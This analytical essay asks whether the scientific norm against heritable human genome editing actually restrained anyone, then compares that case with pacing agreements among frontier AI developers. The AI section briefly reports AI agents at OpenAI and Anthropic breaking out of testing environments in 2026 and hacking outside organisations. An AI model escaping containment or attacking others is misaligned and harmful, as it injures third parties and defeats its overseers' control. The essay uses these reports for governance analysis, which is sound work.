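Bootstrap Bio, in California, had broader ambitions. Jewish World Review reports that Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan founded it after writing a popular essay under pen names about editing adults' genes to make them smarter. The company was looking for investors in June 2025, and Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing* (2025) described its aim as eliminating inherited diseases or enhancing desirable traits. Denecke said the company might run trials on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical research. Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society attributed the two closures to money problems and internal conflict.

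Preventive has the best connections. Lucas Harrington, a former student of Jennifer Doudna, founded it with Matt Krisiloff, whose other company is trying to make human eggs in the laboratory. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley’s race to produce genetically engineered humans*. Preventive says it aims to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* cites a report that the company was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. That country prohibits heritable editing but may allow exceptions, so a company might hope to get permission there that it could not get at home.

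Tie launched Origin Genomics in New York in March 2026. She promised that the company would work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board, on severe inherited diseases, and that it was "solely focused on research". The company also hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement if new laws permit it. According to *Biopolitical Times*, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal restrictions. A state law cannot override a federal one, so this would work only if federal officials did not enforce the restrictions or Congress changed them. When an interviewer asked whether she would always oppose enhancement, she answered that "right now, the technology is not ready for that", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint*. Like the others, this safety argument would weaken as the technique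 improves.

In autumn 2026 Origin had announced no pregnancy, and Tie was making her case in an opinion piece in the journal *Trends in Genetics*.

### What still restrains a private company

Journals and public grants have little influence over a company that sells to parents. Companies now help pay for the university laboratories in place of public grants. Federal funding would have made ethics review compulsory. Without that funding, no law requires a university to send the work to a review board. Columbia sent it to one anyway, and Egli told Scientific American that an independent ethicist had assessed the process.

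The clause in the US federal budget still blocks companies from running trials, but not from doing private laboratory work. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise it, which suggests that the founders took the clause seriously. Some observers expect the Trump administration to be receptive, since it favours deregulation and IVF.

Patents may restrain companies more than they restrained He Jiankui. The Broad Institute licenses base editing and a related method, prime editing. Undark reports that the written licences forbid any use to modify the human germline. Universities need no written licence for internal research, so this term restrains a company that wants to sell embryo editing but does not apply to Egli's laboratory. He Jiankui ignored such a term, but an American company with investors and assets has more to lose from a lawsuit.

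A company also needs a clinic, a doctor and an insurer. Doctors can lose their licences. Insurers could be a strong check because nobody has the data to price a lifetime of claims by a child with a botched edit. But no insurer is known to have taken a public position, and a clinic abroad might operate without insurance.

Few people know how to edit a human embryo well, so a company's staff and advisers have some power over it. Not all of them have refused to work with companies. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University, advises Preventive, as does one of the inventors of prime editing. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who edited embryos at the same university, left in 2025 to help start a biotech company. Amato sees "some naiveté" in the industry about how hard it is to edit embryos properly. A company with critics like her inside is probably safer than one without,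 but their presence also makes the company look respectable.

Reputation also has mixed effects. Origin's promises about ethics boards and serious disease show that it wants approval from doctors and legislators, which gives it a reason to behave. Bootstrap, which asked on its website why only the smart should have access to smart genes, seems to have cared less about such approval.

### The argument over going ahead

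In their November statement, the gene therapy organisations asked regulators, funders, editors and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who pursued heritable editing outside established ethical and legal frameworks. They also wanted countries to cooperate against medical tourism. These measures are better suited to restraining a company than a refusal to publish is, because a start-up needs credibility with investors and partners.

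That August, Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, repeated the call for a moratorium, citing little medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. They asked for "at least the next 10 years", so it would end more than a year after the ten-year moratorium proposed in May 2025. If each new call restarts the ten years, the moratorium has no real end date, and companies will treat it as a ban. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, called the Columbia preprint exciting but still wanted a temporary moratorium.

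The best argument for careful development begins with cost. Somatic gene therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient and have to reach cells throughout an organ. Before he founded Preventive, Harrington estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. The clearest candidates are couples whose embryos would all inherit a disease. Undark reports an estimate that these couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, but sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of couples certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Amato would start with couples whose embryos would all be affected and later, if editing proved safe, include women who produce too few embryos to discard any.

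Tie also argues against secrecy. She told Michigan Public that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency". On this view, the alternative is that somebody repeats He Jiankui's experiment in secret. The Columbia study supports her argument, but only for research. Egli's group reported mosaicism, stray edits and a toxic form of the editor, so other laboratories can now avoid those mistakes. He Jiankui's manuscript, by contrast, left out the mosaicism in his embryos.

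But openness helps much less once a company starts a pregnancy. Publishing a protocol doesn't make a mosaic child healthier, and an ethics board that the company chooses cannot settle whether society wants edited children at all. Published methods also help people who publish nothing. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zimmer that the Columbia group was giving "baby improvers" a "how-to manual". He would rather clinics kept screening embryos, since IVF has worked safely some 15 million times.

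The opponents' best argument is about business, and it would hold even if editing were safe. A dozen births a year in the United States will not repay investors, so a company there will sooner or later need customers who could have had healthy children without it. Max Berry, who co-founded a company called Nucleostream, reached the same conclusion and welcomed it. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, he showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement", and said that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Benjamin Hurlbut, a critic of the earlier summits, worries about the pressure on parents. He expects many to edit reluctantly, because other parents do it or because they want to spare a child discrimination.

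Both sides say the public supports them. In his Berkeley talk, Berry showed a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. Armstrong posted similar Pew results when he announced that he was looking to invest in embryo editing. But majorities in 16 of the 20 countries also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. People who give both answers have probably not thought much about either, so neither side should cite these answers as support.

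### Signs that the norm is giving way

Better tools alone do not mean that the norm is failing. Alexis Komor, a scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American university laboratories. She thought the Columbia team may have broken it and said the work "kind of opens the floodgates". If such an agreement existed, it was stricter than the summits' written rule, which Egli followed.

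Better evidence would come from what people say in public, what institutions permit, and what happens to somebody who breaks the rule:

| Sign | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Respected scientists argue openly for clinical use | A few do, mostly with conditions |
| Mainstream institutions host companies that want it | The Hastings Center did |
| A company drops its promise to do only research | Origin has not |
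| Patent holders allow use on the germline | The Broad Institute still forbids it |
| Congress removes the budget clause | The House kept it in its 2027 bill |
| Someone starts a pregnancy and keeps their post and funding | No known case |

The top two rows have changed the most. In April 2026 the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, held a debate between Tie and the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen on whether to edit human life. Both argued in favour, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*. Beforehand, Tie said that early-stage start-ups don't usually get such invitations.

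Private opinion may have moved further still. A reporter whose article the Center for Genetics and Society reposted had started hearing from scientists who "secretly think it's time to stop being stodgy" about editing embryos, though most were too timid to say so publicly. The reporter could not count them, and scientists who like the idea are more likely to contact someone who has just interviewed Tie. Still, when people follow a norm mainly because they expect to be condemned for breaking it, the norm can weaken quickly once a few speak up and face no consequences.

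The last row matters most. Scientists condemned He Jiankui at once, and his university soon fired him. If a company announces the birth of a genome-edited baby at a clinic abroad and scientists mostly argue about the quality of its data, the norm will no longer hold, even if every statement and law is still in place.

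## Whether the norm did the restraining

The norm against heritable editing is the shared expectation that nobody starts a pregnancy with an edited embryo, backed by blame and loss of standing. It has succeeded if it prevented births that would otherwise have happened. Nobody can count those, so people count the births that did happen, and by that measure the norm has done well since He Jiankui's project. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* describes his as the only known case that has led to births. In July 2026, KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* still described the next case as yet to come. The last known birth from He's project was due in August 2019, so a little over seven years have passed without another known birth.

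Baltimore and Lovell-Badge also know of no further attempts, but they are "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". They claim only that such statements give scientists guidance and grounding when considering new technologies. Their reluctance is more persuasive because they chaired all three summits between them and had more reason than most people to take the credit. Other possible explanations for the lack of further attempts include the law, technical failure, low medical need and He Jiankui's punishment.

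### Law, technical failure and punishment

*Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes both China and the United States as having binding rules backed by prison sentences. That is right for China, but no US federal statute makes heritable editing itself a crime, so a prison sentence there would presumably be for something like running an unauthorised trial.

The effects of law and norm are hard to separate because both became stronger after 2018. Soni (2024), in *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, describes a flurry of regulatory activity after the Hong Kong announcement. In May 2019 several leading Chinese ethicists published six proposals in *Nature*, including regulation, registration and monitoring, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. China had changed its civil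 and criminal law by the end of 2020. If the ethicists' pressure helped produce those laws, the norm deserves some credit for whatever the laws prevented. But the Oviedo Convention dates from 1997, and Congress passed the American budget clause with little discussion, so much of the law would probably exist without the summits.

Technical failure is a weaker explanation for the restraint than it looks. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge remark on the "relative ease" with which He Jiankui edited embryos, "albeit very badly". The chromosome damage that laboratories reported in 2020 deters people who hold themselves to a standard of safety, but it would not have deterred somebody who didn't check for it or didn't care. Some of that standard comes from the norm, but most doctors would refuse to transfer an embryo with a missing chromosome even if no summit had ever been held.

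He Jiankui's prison sentence fits the timing best. The summit had already put its rule in writing when he began, and *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* notes that Chinese guidelines also prohibited his project. He went ahead anyway, less than four years after the Napa group published its recommendations. If attempts had continued at random at a rate of one every four years, the chance of none in the next seven would have been about 17%. One case is far too few to estimate a rate, but this hints that something changed after 2018. The sentence and China's new criminal law are obvious possible causes. Scientists' condemnation of him is another, because it showed anyone who had doubted it that colleagues would enforce the norm.

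He Jiankui remained defiant after prison, as Stein (2025) reports in *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot*. His prison sentence may have had more effect on people who were less committed and had more to lose.

### The couples whom embryo testing cannot help

Very few couples have a medical reason to want heritable editing, because embryo testing can find an unaffected embryo unless every embryo will have the disease. That happens only when both parents carry two faulty copies of the gene for a recessive disease, or when at least one parent carries two for a dominant disease.

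The estimate of fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States comes from a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, according to Undark. The researchers thought even that was probably too high, because they had not allowed for the effects of disease on lifespan and choice of partner. IVF led to about 96,000 American births in 2023, so a dozen would be about one in 8,000.

The 2020 international commission thought that India, with 1.35 billion people, might have as many as 200 couples certain to pass on beta thalassaemia. Sub-Saharan Africa may have far more such couples because of sickle cell disease, but probably few of them could afford IVF. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British policy body, pointed out in 2018 that some couples will choose to adopt, use a donor's eggs or sperm, or accept that their child may have the condition.

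The numbers may grow. KSL notes that more patients are receiving somatic gene-editing treatments, which leave them able to pass on their mutations. If treatment lets more people with two faulty copies live long and well enough to have children, more of them will have children with each other.

Low medical need helps to explain why few doctors have pressed for heritable editing. It cannot explain why nobody repeated He Jiankui's experiment, since his couples didn't need it either. It also has little bearing on companies that hope to sell taller or cleverer children. Experts told Undark they doubted that editing would work for complex traits such as intelligence, so a company willing to break the norm for money may not yet have much to sell.

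### What scientists said about governing themselves

Researchers based mainly at the University of North Carolina have been studying since 2018 how people in genome editing think the field should be governed. Conley, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *A New Governance Approach to Regulating Human Genome Editing*, reported early findings, mostly from conferences and policy documents because the interviews had only begun. The audience at CRISPRcon, a 2018 conference, rated international regulation of germline editing as highly important but not very feasible. A speaker at a meeting of genome engineers that year warned that regulation would "drive creative people underground". A bioethicist from Singapore argued in 2020 that a reputation for rogue science could be a real sanction for a country, as China had learned.

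Conley and colleagues then rated four approaches against what people in the field seemed to want:

| | International treaty | National laws | Self-governance | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists keep control | Poor | Poor | Good | Mixed |
| Enforcement | Good | Good | Poor | Mixed |
| Same rules across countries | Good | Poor | Poor | Mixed |
| Public trust | Good | Mixed | Poor | Mixed |
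| Easy to set up | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Good |

Conley and colleagues use the term "new governance" for a mixed network in which governments, companies, journals, funders and campaign groups set and enforce rules together. These groups can withhold money, publication, jobs and membership. Conley and colleagues favour this approach because it is the only one without a poor rating, though four of its five ratings are mixed.

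They compare it to the Equator Principles, under which the biggest global banks agreed to apply the World Bank's social and environmental standards to large projects in developing countries. The banks joined quickly and monitored their borrowers with reasonable diligence. But it is unclear whether the projects did less harm, and some sponsors may have turned to lenders in Russia and China that had not signed. Embryo editing could likewise move to non-members.

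The project later put the question to scientists directly. In *Scientists' Views on Scientific Self-Governance for Human Genome Editing Research* (2022), a survey of 212 US-based scientists, most did not think scientists should be allowed to govern this research by themselves. Their main reasons were conflicts of interest, the inevitability of rare "bad apples", the historical record and the limits of scientific expertise. They wanted other professions and the public to have a say. But most of the 81 scientists from around the world interviewed for *Public participation in human genome editing research governance* saw public engagement as merely informing people about the science. *Human heritable genome editing and its governance* (Cadigan, Waltz and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with governance professionals as well as scientists.

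These opinions about how to govern the field don't measure whether the norm changed anybody's behaviour. But the point about bad apples matters for judging the norm, because a count of births depends on the least scrupulous person who has the skill. A norm can restrain thousands of scientists and still fail because of one. The count can also stay at zero for years when the norm restrains hardly anyone, if nobody has much reason to try.

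### How little seven quiet years prove

An example with invented numbers shows how little the quiet proves. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether the norm matters. If it does, they put the chance of seven years without a birth at 0.8. If it doesn't, they still put it at 0.6, because the law, technical problems, low need and fear of prison could have produced the same result. After seven quiet years, the probability that the norm matters is:

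(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 57%

Seven years of evidence have moved them from 50% to 57%. Other numbers would change the result, but the shift is small whenever the quiet is nearly as likely without the norm as with it. To reach 90%, they would need to put the chance of quiet at something like 0.9 with the norm and only 0.1 without it. Given the other explanations for the quiet, it is hard to believe that a birth would have been so close to certain without the norm.

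The example also assumes that every birth becomes public. Suppose only half do. The chance of hearing about a birth then falls from 0.2 to 0.1 if the norm matters, and from 0.4 to 0.2 if it doesn't. Seven years without hearing of one then raises the probability that the norm matters to only 53%.

The birth of a gene-edited baby could well stay secret. The world heard about He Jiankui's twins partly because he wanted publicity. In MIT Technology Review's *The transhumanist DIY designer baby funded with bitcoin* (2019), a reporter describes meeting a man named Bishop, known for his role in Bitcoin, who said he was working on a designer baby project. Someone with private money and no academic career has no need to publish, and parents may well want privacy. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who was surprised by how many companies took up embryo editing in 2025, told Undark that "maybe some people know more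 than scientists know in academic labs". He was speculating, and there is no public evidence of a secret birth, but one would expect silence about this kind of project whether or not it had succeeded.

Better evidence would come from situations in which the norm and its rivals predict different behaviour.

### Plans dropped before officials acted

If a scientist gave up a plan because colleagues objected, before any official intervened, the norm would be a much better explanation than the law. None of the well-documented cases fits this description. He Jiankui ignored the colleagues who told him to stop. In Russia, a ministry refused to permit Denis Rebrikov's plan, and Conley and colleagues note that he had still not abandoned it in September 2020. By then Rebrikov had faced a year of criticism, and He Jiankui had been in prison for months. The criticism and the imprisonment may have made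 Rebrikov more careful to ask for permission, but they did not change his aim.

The abandoned plans in Ukraine and Turkey might be successes for the norm, but Lovell-Badge did not say who stopped them. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio closed because of quarrels and money. The "gentleman's agreement" that Alexis Komor described among American universities would count as a success for the norm if it existed, although the ban on federal funding gave those laboratories another reason to avoid working with embryos.

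This test can miss some of the norm's effect, because a fertility doctor who considers transferring an edited embryo, imagines what colleagues would say and drops the idea leaves no record. Researchers could ask doctors and embryologists, in confidence, whether they had ever considered it and what had put them off. Even a few dozen honest answers would be more informative than another year without a reported case.

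### Countries without a law

The law cannot explain restraint in countries that have no relevant law. The 2020 survey found 28 countries with no relevant policy, and nobody is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo in any of them. Clinics in several countries sold three-person IVF to infertile women with almost no evidence that it helped them, but they are not known to have sold embryo editing.

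The contrast between three-person IVF and heritable editing is probably the best evidence that the norm matters. Scientists had jointly condemned heritable editing but never three-person IVF, which Britain had licensed. But the larger market for three-person IVF could account for much of the contrast, and moving a nucleus between eggs is closer to what fertility clinics already do than editing DNA is.

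Preventive's reported interest in working abroad may be a harder test of the norm. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, the company denied a Wall Street Journal report about its plans and said it was doing only preclinical research. The denial suggests that the company still thinks a reputation for making edited babies would hurt it. But it may have been worried about regulators and investors rather than scientists, and a denial is easy to make.

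### Conduct after the safety objection

If someone found a safe way to edit embryos and companies still waited for public approval, technical failure could no longer explain their restraint. Nobody can run this test yet, because no method is safe enough. The early signs are discouraging. In September 2026 Stein reported that Origin Genomics aimed to prove that the potential benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweighed the risks. Success would answer the safety objection but would not settle whether society wants edited children.

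Even cautious supporters might relax conditions such as the 2020 commission's rule against editing and transferring embryos that would have been healthy anyway. Paula Amato suggested to Undark that if editing proved safe, treating such embryos might resemble giving preventive HIV drugs to healthy people at high risk. She also expected some people to then argue for enhancement, which she did not endorse. The rule protecting healthy embryos therefore seems to depend heavily on editing being dangerous.

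### Which parts held

University laboratories have not used edited embryos to start pregnancies, including Dieter Egli's, which had private money and one of the best tools available for research. Scientists also condemned He Jiankui immediately, and no leading journal is known to have published his paper. These parts of the norm influence people who want their colleagues' respect.

The norm did not stop He Jiankui, a determined scientist who believed he would be admired for breaking it, and the part of it that depended on scientists reporting each other failed completely in his case. No well-funded company that believes its method is safe has tested the norm yet.

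The norm's largest effect was probably indirect. Because scientists had publicly agreed that heritable editing was irresponsible, officials in China and Russia could act against it with expert support and little fear of seeming hostile to science. The norm probably explains much of the restraint in universities, but elsewhere it seems to have mattered mainly where a government was willing to enforce it.

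## How AI developers differ from embryo editors

China and Russia gave up little by backing the norm against heritable editing, because neither government was counting on edited children. Many governments are counting on AI. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, would therefore lack the support that mattered most in genome editing if they agreed on pacing, meaning that they deliberately slow down so that safety work can keep up. In some other ways they should be easier to restrain than embryo editors:

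| Condition | Heritable genome editing | Frontier AI | Easier to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could break the rule | Thousands of clinics and laboratories | A small number of companies | AI |
| Reward for going first | Fame, perhaps a niche market | Customers, investors, national advantage | Embryo editing |
| The forbidden act | Transferring an edited embryo | Passing some level of capability | Embryo editing |
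| Visibility | Looks like ordinary IVF | Needs large data centres | AI, for now |
| Gatekeepers | Journals, funders, clinics | Chip makers, investors, large customers | Unclear |
| Law | 75 of 106 countries surveyed prohibit it | No country is known to prohibit it | Embryo editing |
| What governments want | Few want it | Most want more of it | Embryo editing |
| Who is harmed | One family and its descendants | Possibly strangers anywhere | Unclear |

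### Few developers, with more to gain

An embryo editor needs only a small laboratory, a fertility clinic and a few trained people, so the norm has to restrain even the least scrupulous of the thousands who could do it. Only a few companies can afford the chips, electricity and staff to train a frontier model. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke, 2021) reviewed six attempts by private groups to reduce the risks of a technology and found that such attempts were more likely in small fields. Loke thought the AI community as a whole might be too big for this, but was more hopeful about the few groups trying to build AI with broadly human abilities.

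A shared promise could be more likely to hold among a few AI developers than among many clinics. If, hypothetically, ten developers each had a 95% chance of keeping it for a year, independently of the others, all ten would keep it about 60% of the time. A thousand clinics would each need about a 99.95% chance for all of them to keep it as often.

Whether an AI developer keeps to an agreement would depend on what the others do. When He Jiankui broke the rule against creating gene-edited babies, no other scientist had to do the same to keep up. But if one developer trains a much better model, the others may lose customers, investors and staff every month they hold back. An agreement among ten companies is easier to reach than one among a thousand clinics, but it could also collapse all at once, because one breach gives every other company a reason to follow.

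### The line between research and use

Transferring an edited embryo to a uterus is a single event, and everyone can agree on whether it has happened. AI developers, by contrast, improve a model in many steps, and they can get much of the same gain from one huge training run, several smaller ones or a better algorithm. Any limit on the pace of development therefore has to rest on a measurement, and companies will argue about whether a model has reached the limit.

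Microsoft asked experts in eight fields what AI developers could learn about testing, and drew a lesson from genome editing that avoids this problem. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* concludes that risk thresholds for a general-purpose technology are hard to set in the abstract, and that people can judge the risks better once someone applies it to a particular use. The law professor Alta Charo, who co-wrote the genome editing case study, made the same point in Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*: "we don't regulate genome editing; we regulate the things that use genome editing."

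This describes the rule against heritable editing well. Daniel Kluttz, who oversees sensitive uses of AI at Microsoft, welcomed the approach but said the analogy was inexact because AI includes both general models and the applications built on them. Microsoft also has an interest in the lesson, because it sells general AI systems, and rules about uses put more of the burden on its customers.

The lesson is weakest for pacing, because a model can do harm before anyone puts it to use. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. An edited embryo in a dish can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory.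 The embryo rule has stayed workable because it separates research from use, but drawing the same line in AI would miss much of the danger.

Another distinction Charo described, between drugs and foods, fits AI better. American regulators must approve new drugs, which are unfamiliar and can cause serious injury, before they are sold, but most foods made from familiar ingredients don't need approval. By that test, a new frontier model looks much more like a drug than a food.

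### What outsiders can see and refuse

Outsiders should find an AI agreement easier to check than one on embryo editing, because a clinic can transfer an edited embryo without anyone outside noticing, but a company can't easily hide a data centre that uses as much power as a town. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that governments control physical things far more easily than knowledge or software. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, concentrated on nuclear material, weapons tests and missiles.

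Vermeer counts genetic engineering among the technologies with physical assets that governments can control, and notes that strict laws cover trials on people. He Jiankui's case suggests that this overestimates governments' control, because one doubtful ethics approval was enough for him to proceed even though his embryos were physical and laws on trials existed. AI chips are harder to hide than embryos because a frontier developer needs so many of them.

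However, an observer outside a data centre can't tell whether its computers are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The finished model is also a file that somebody can copy or steal. Vermeer's history of encryption shows how hard it is to contain software. For about two decades, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad still got it, and the weakened "export-grade" versions left security flaws that engineers were still finding long after the restrictions ended.

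The visibility of frontier training also depends on it staying expensive. Vermeer warns that if people could create dangerous models with ordinary computers, governments might have no effective physical control. AI would then be much more like embryo editing, and restraint would depend on the same kind of norm that failed to stop He Jiankui.

AI's gatekeepers could do more than genome editing's to restrain developers, but they have much less reason to. A frontier developer needs chips, data centres, investors and large customers, but not a paper in *Nature* or a public grant. Loke found a useful precedent in companies that make DNA to order, whose large pharmaceutical customers pressed them to screen orders and buyers for signs of danger. Banks or hospitals that buy AI could make similar demands. Chip makers have even more power, but they earn more when developers train more, whereas a journal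 loses little by refusing a paper.

### What the law requires in December 2026

A clinic that transfers an edited embryo breaks the law in most countries that have a relevant policy, but an AI developer could usually break a pacing agreement legally. Existing AI rules cover how companies manage and disclose risk, not how fast they advance.

**European Union.** The AI Act grants the widest powers. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that officials can demand documents, commission independent evaluations and get access to source code. They can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global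 annual turnover or €15 million. According to The Next Web, the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and it can be fined just for refusing to provide information. A company might accept a 3% fine to get ahead of competitors, but it probably wouldn't accept losing the European market. The Next Web reported that the enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect.

It is not yet clear whether the Act covers the break-ins. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details, and Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt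 that the Act applies, because the models were still being tested. The companies had intended those tests to stay inside a closed environment, but the break-ins had real victims. If the lawyers are right, Europe's strictest AI law does not apply early enough in a model's development to cover accidents like these.

The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as its standards institute's risk management framework. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI went somewhat further, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department abruptly forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it pointed out that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability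 that had prompted the order. A state can therefore stop a developer much faster than a summit can, but stopping one company achieves little if its competitors carry on.

States have filled part of the gap. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, lists the three strongest state laws:

- **California, 2025:** Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which helps with the problem the EU faces.
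- **New York, 2025:** The RAISE Act builds on California's law.
- **Illinois, 2026:** Senate Bill 315 was the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors.

The lawmakers behind these laws have since asked companies to agree on pacing, so they evidently don't think the laws will slow anyone down.

**China.** The government regulates AI largely as a service to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they too barely cover models still inside a laboratory.

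### Governments' wishes and the spread of harm

These laws are mild partly because governments want what developers are making. Vermeer notes that many analysts consider AI critical to economic competitiveness and military advantage. No government has thought of edited children that way. Chinese officials jailed He Jiankui without doing the country much harm, but a government that punished its leading AI developer for moving too fast might fear helping a rival.

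Governments still have a reason to act, because harm from AI can spread further than harm from embryo editing. He Jiankui put three children at risk, and perhaps their descendants. The AI agents attacked organisations that had no part in the tests. People who never agreed to a risk have a good claim to protection from it, so restraint should attract more support for AI than it did for embryo editing.

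AI development also leaves less room for failure than embryo editing. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* treats the 2018 births as a warning for AI, because China and the WHO acted only after them. AI developers may not be able to learn from a first serious violation, as geneticists could, if it does irreversible damage.

### What earlier comparisons conclude

Vermeer proposes different models for different kinds of AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on things that inspectors can monitor, nuclear agreements are the best guide. If it poses little risk, governments can leave the rules largely to private bodies, as they did with the Internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, genetic engineering is the better guide. By this reasoning, today's frontier developers have more to learn from nuclear inspectors than from the genome editing summits.

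Vermeer also concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed unless people agree on the risks. In the 1970s, a fairly small group of biologists shared a narrow worry about laboratory safety. AI researchers had no such consensus in 2024, and Vermeer notes that even many of those who signed a 2023 call for a pause ignored it. But he allows that an incident could bring agreement. The break-ins of 2026 are probably the closest to such an incident so far, and the state lawmakers called them a "warning shot". They were not a catastrophe, though, and a developer can treat them as security failures to fix rather than as a reason to slow down.

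Loke's review is a little more encouraging. Besides a small field, it found four things that made self-governance more likely: visible risks, a threat of government regulation, support from gatekeepers, and support from respected scientists. Frontier AI now has most of these, but it clearly lacks support from gatekeepers. The break-ins made the risks visible, several governments have begun to regulate, and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned of extreme danger.

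This evidence is thin. Loke spent an hour or two on each of about twenty candidate cases, scored them by judgement, and warned that many of the six chosen came from biotechnology. The factors also help predict whether people will attempt self-governance, which is much easier than making it last. Heritable editing had visible risks, famous scientists and willing journals, but He Jiankui still edited embryos.

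### A race between states

Some people will object that none of this matters, because the United States and China are racing and neither will let its companies wait. The Australian Institute's commentary makes a similar case against a pause. It describes a race driven by capital, fear and expertise that no single regulator controls, and argues that governments should try to control the most dangerous uses instead.

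History gives this objection some support. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, to keep the work from Germany. Loke ranks this among the two most successful of the six cases. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We’ve Been Here Before*, are more critical. Some physicists refused, and nobody could compel them. When papers on fission became scarce in a leading American journal, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues in the Soviet Union took it as confirmation that fission had military uses, and pressed their government harder. Both views may be right, because secrecy can slow one rival while alerting another. If American AI companies suddenly stopped publishing, Chinese officials might likewise suspect a secret project rather than a pause.

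Vermeer offers a more hopeful example from the Cold War, when five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined its consensus. But the Soviet Union was then secretly building a biological weapons programme that used the new genetics, so the scientists' agreement evidently did not restrain the Soviet military.

Nuclear agreements are a better answer to the objection. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. Governments agreed to limits in the middle of an arms race, and it helped that they could monitor much of what they were limiting. A race is therefore fatal to an agreement that, like the embryo norm, relies on reputation and on each government punishing its own companies. It is less of a problem for an agreement that lets each side check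 the other. A race between countries also doesn't prevent cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete fiercely but answer to the same government.

### Restraint when money is at stake

A harder objection to answer is that genome editing shows only that scientists can hold back when there is little money to lose. Few couples need heritable editing, and no company has had a product to sell. A frontier AI developer that waits may give up a lot of revenue.

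Companies in other parts of biology have accepted rules that cost them money. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted rules for recombinant DNA after a board that included doctors and other citizens spent months questioning scientists in public. Aidinoff and Kaiser note that the rules went beyond the federal ones and included regular inspections, and that the city still became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The DNA makers in Loke's review agreed to screen orders when four companies controlled 80% of the market. The US government later published guidance that was weaker than the companies' standards. Drug companies registered their trials in large numbers once journals required it.

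However, all these companies could still sell and improve their products, though the rules added costs. Encryption is a harder test. In 1979 American intelligence officials began talks with academics that led to an agreement on limited security reviews of research. That agreement broke down as encryption became valuable to banks, shops and software companies. There is some evidence that American firms lost market share because of export restrictions that their foreign competitors did not face. A report criticized the restrictions in 1996, and the government largely dropped them within a few years.

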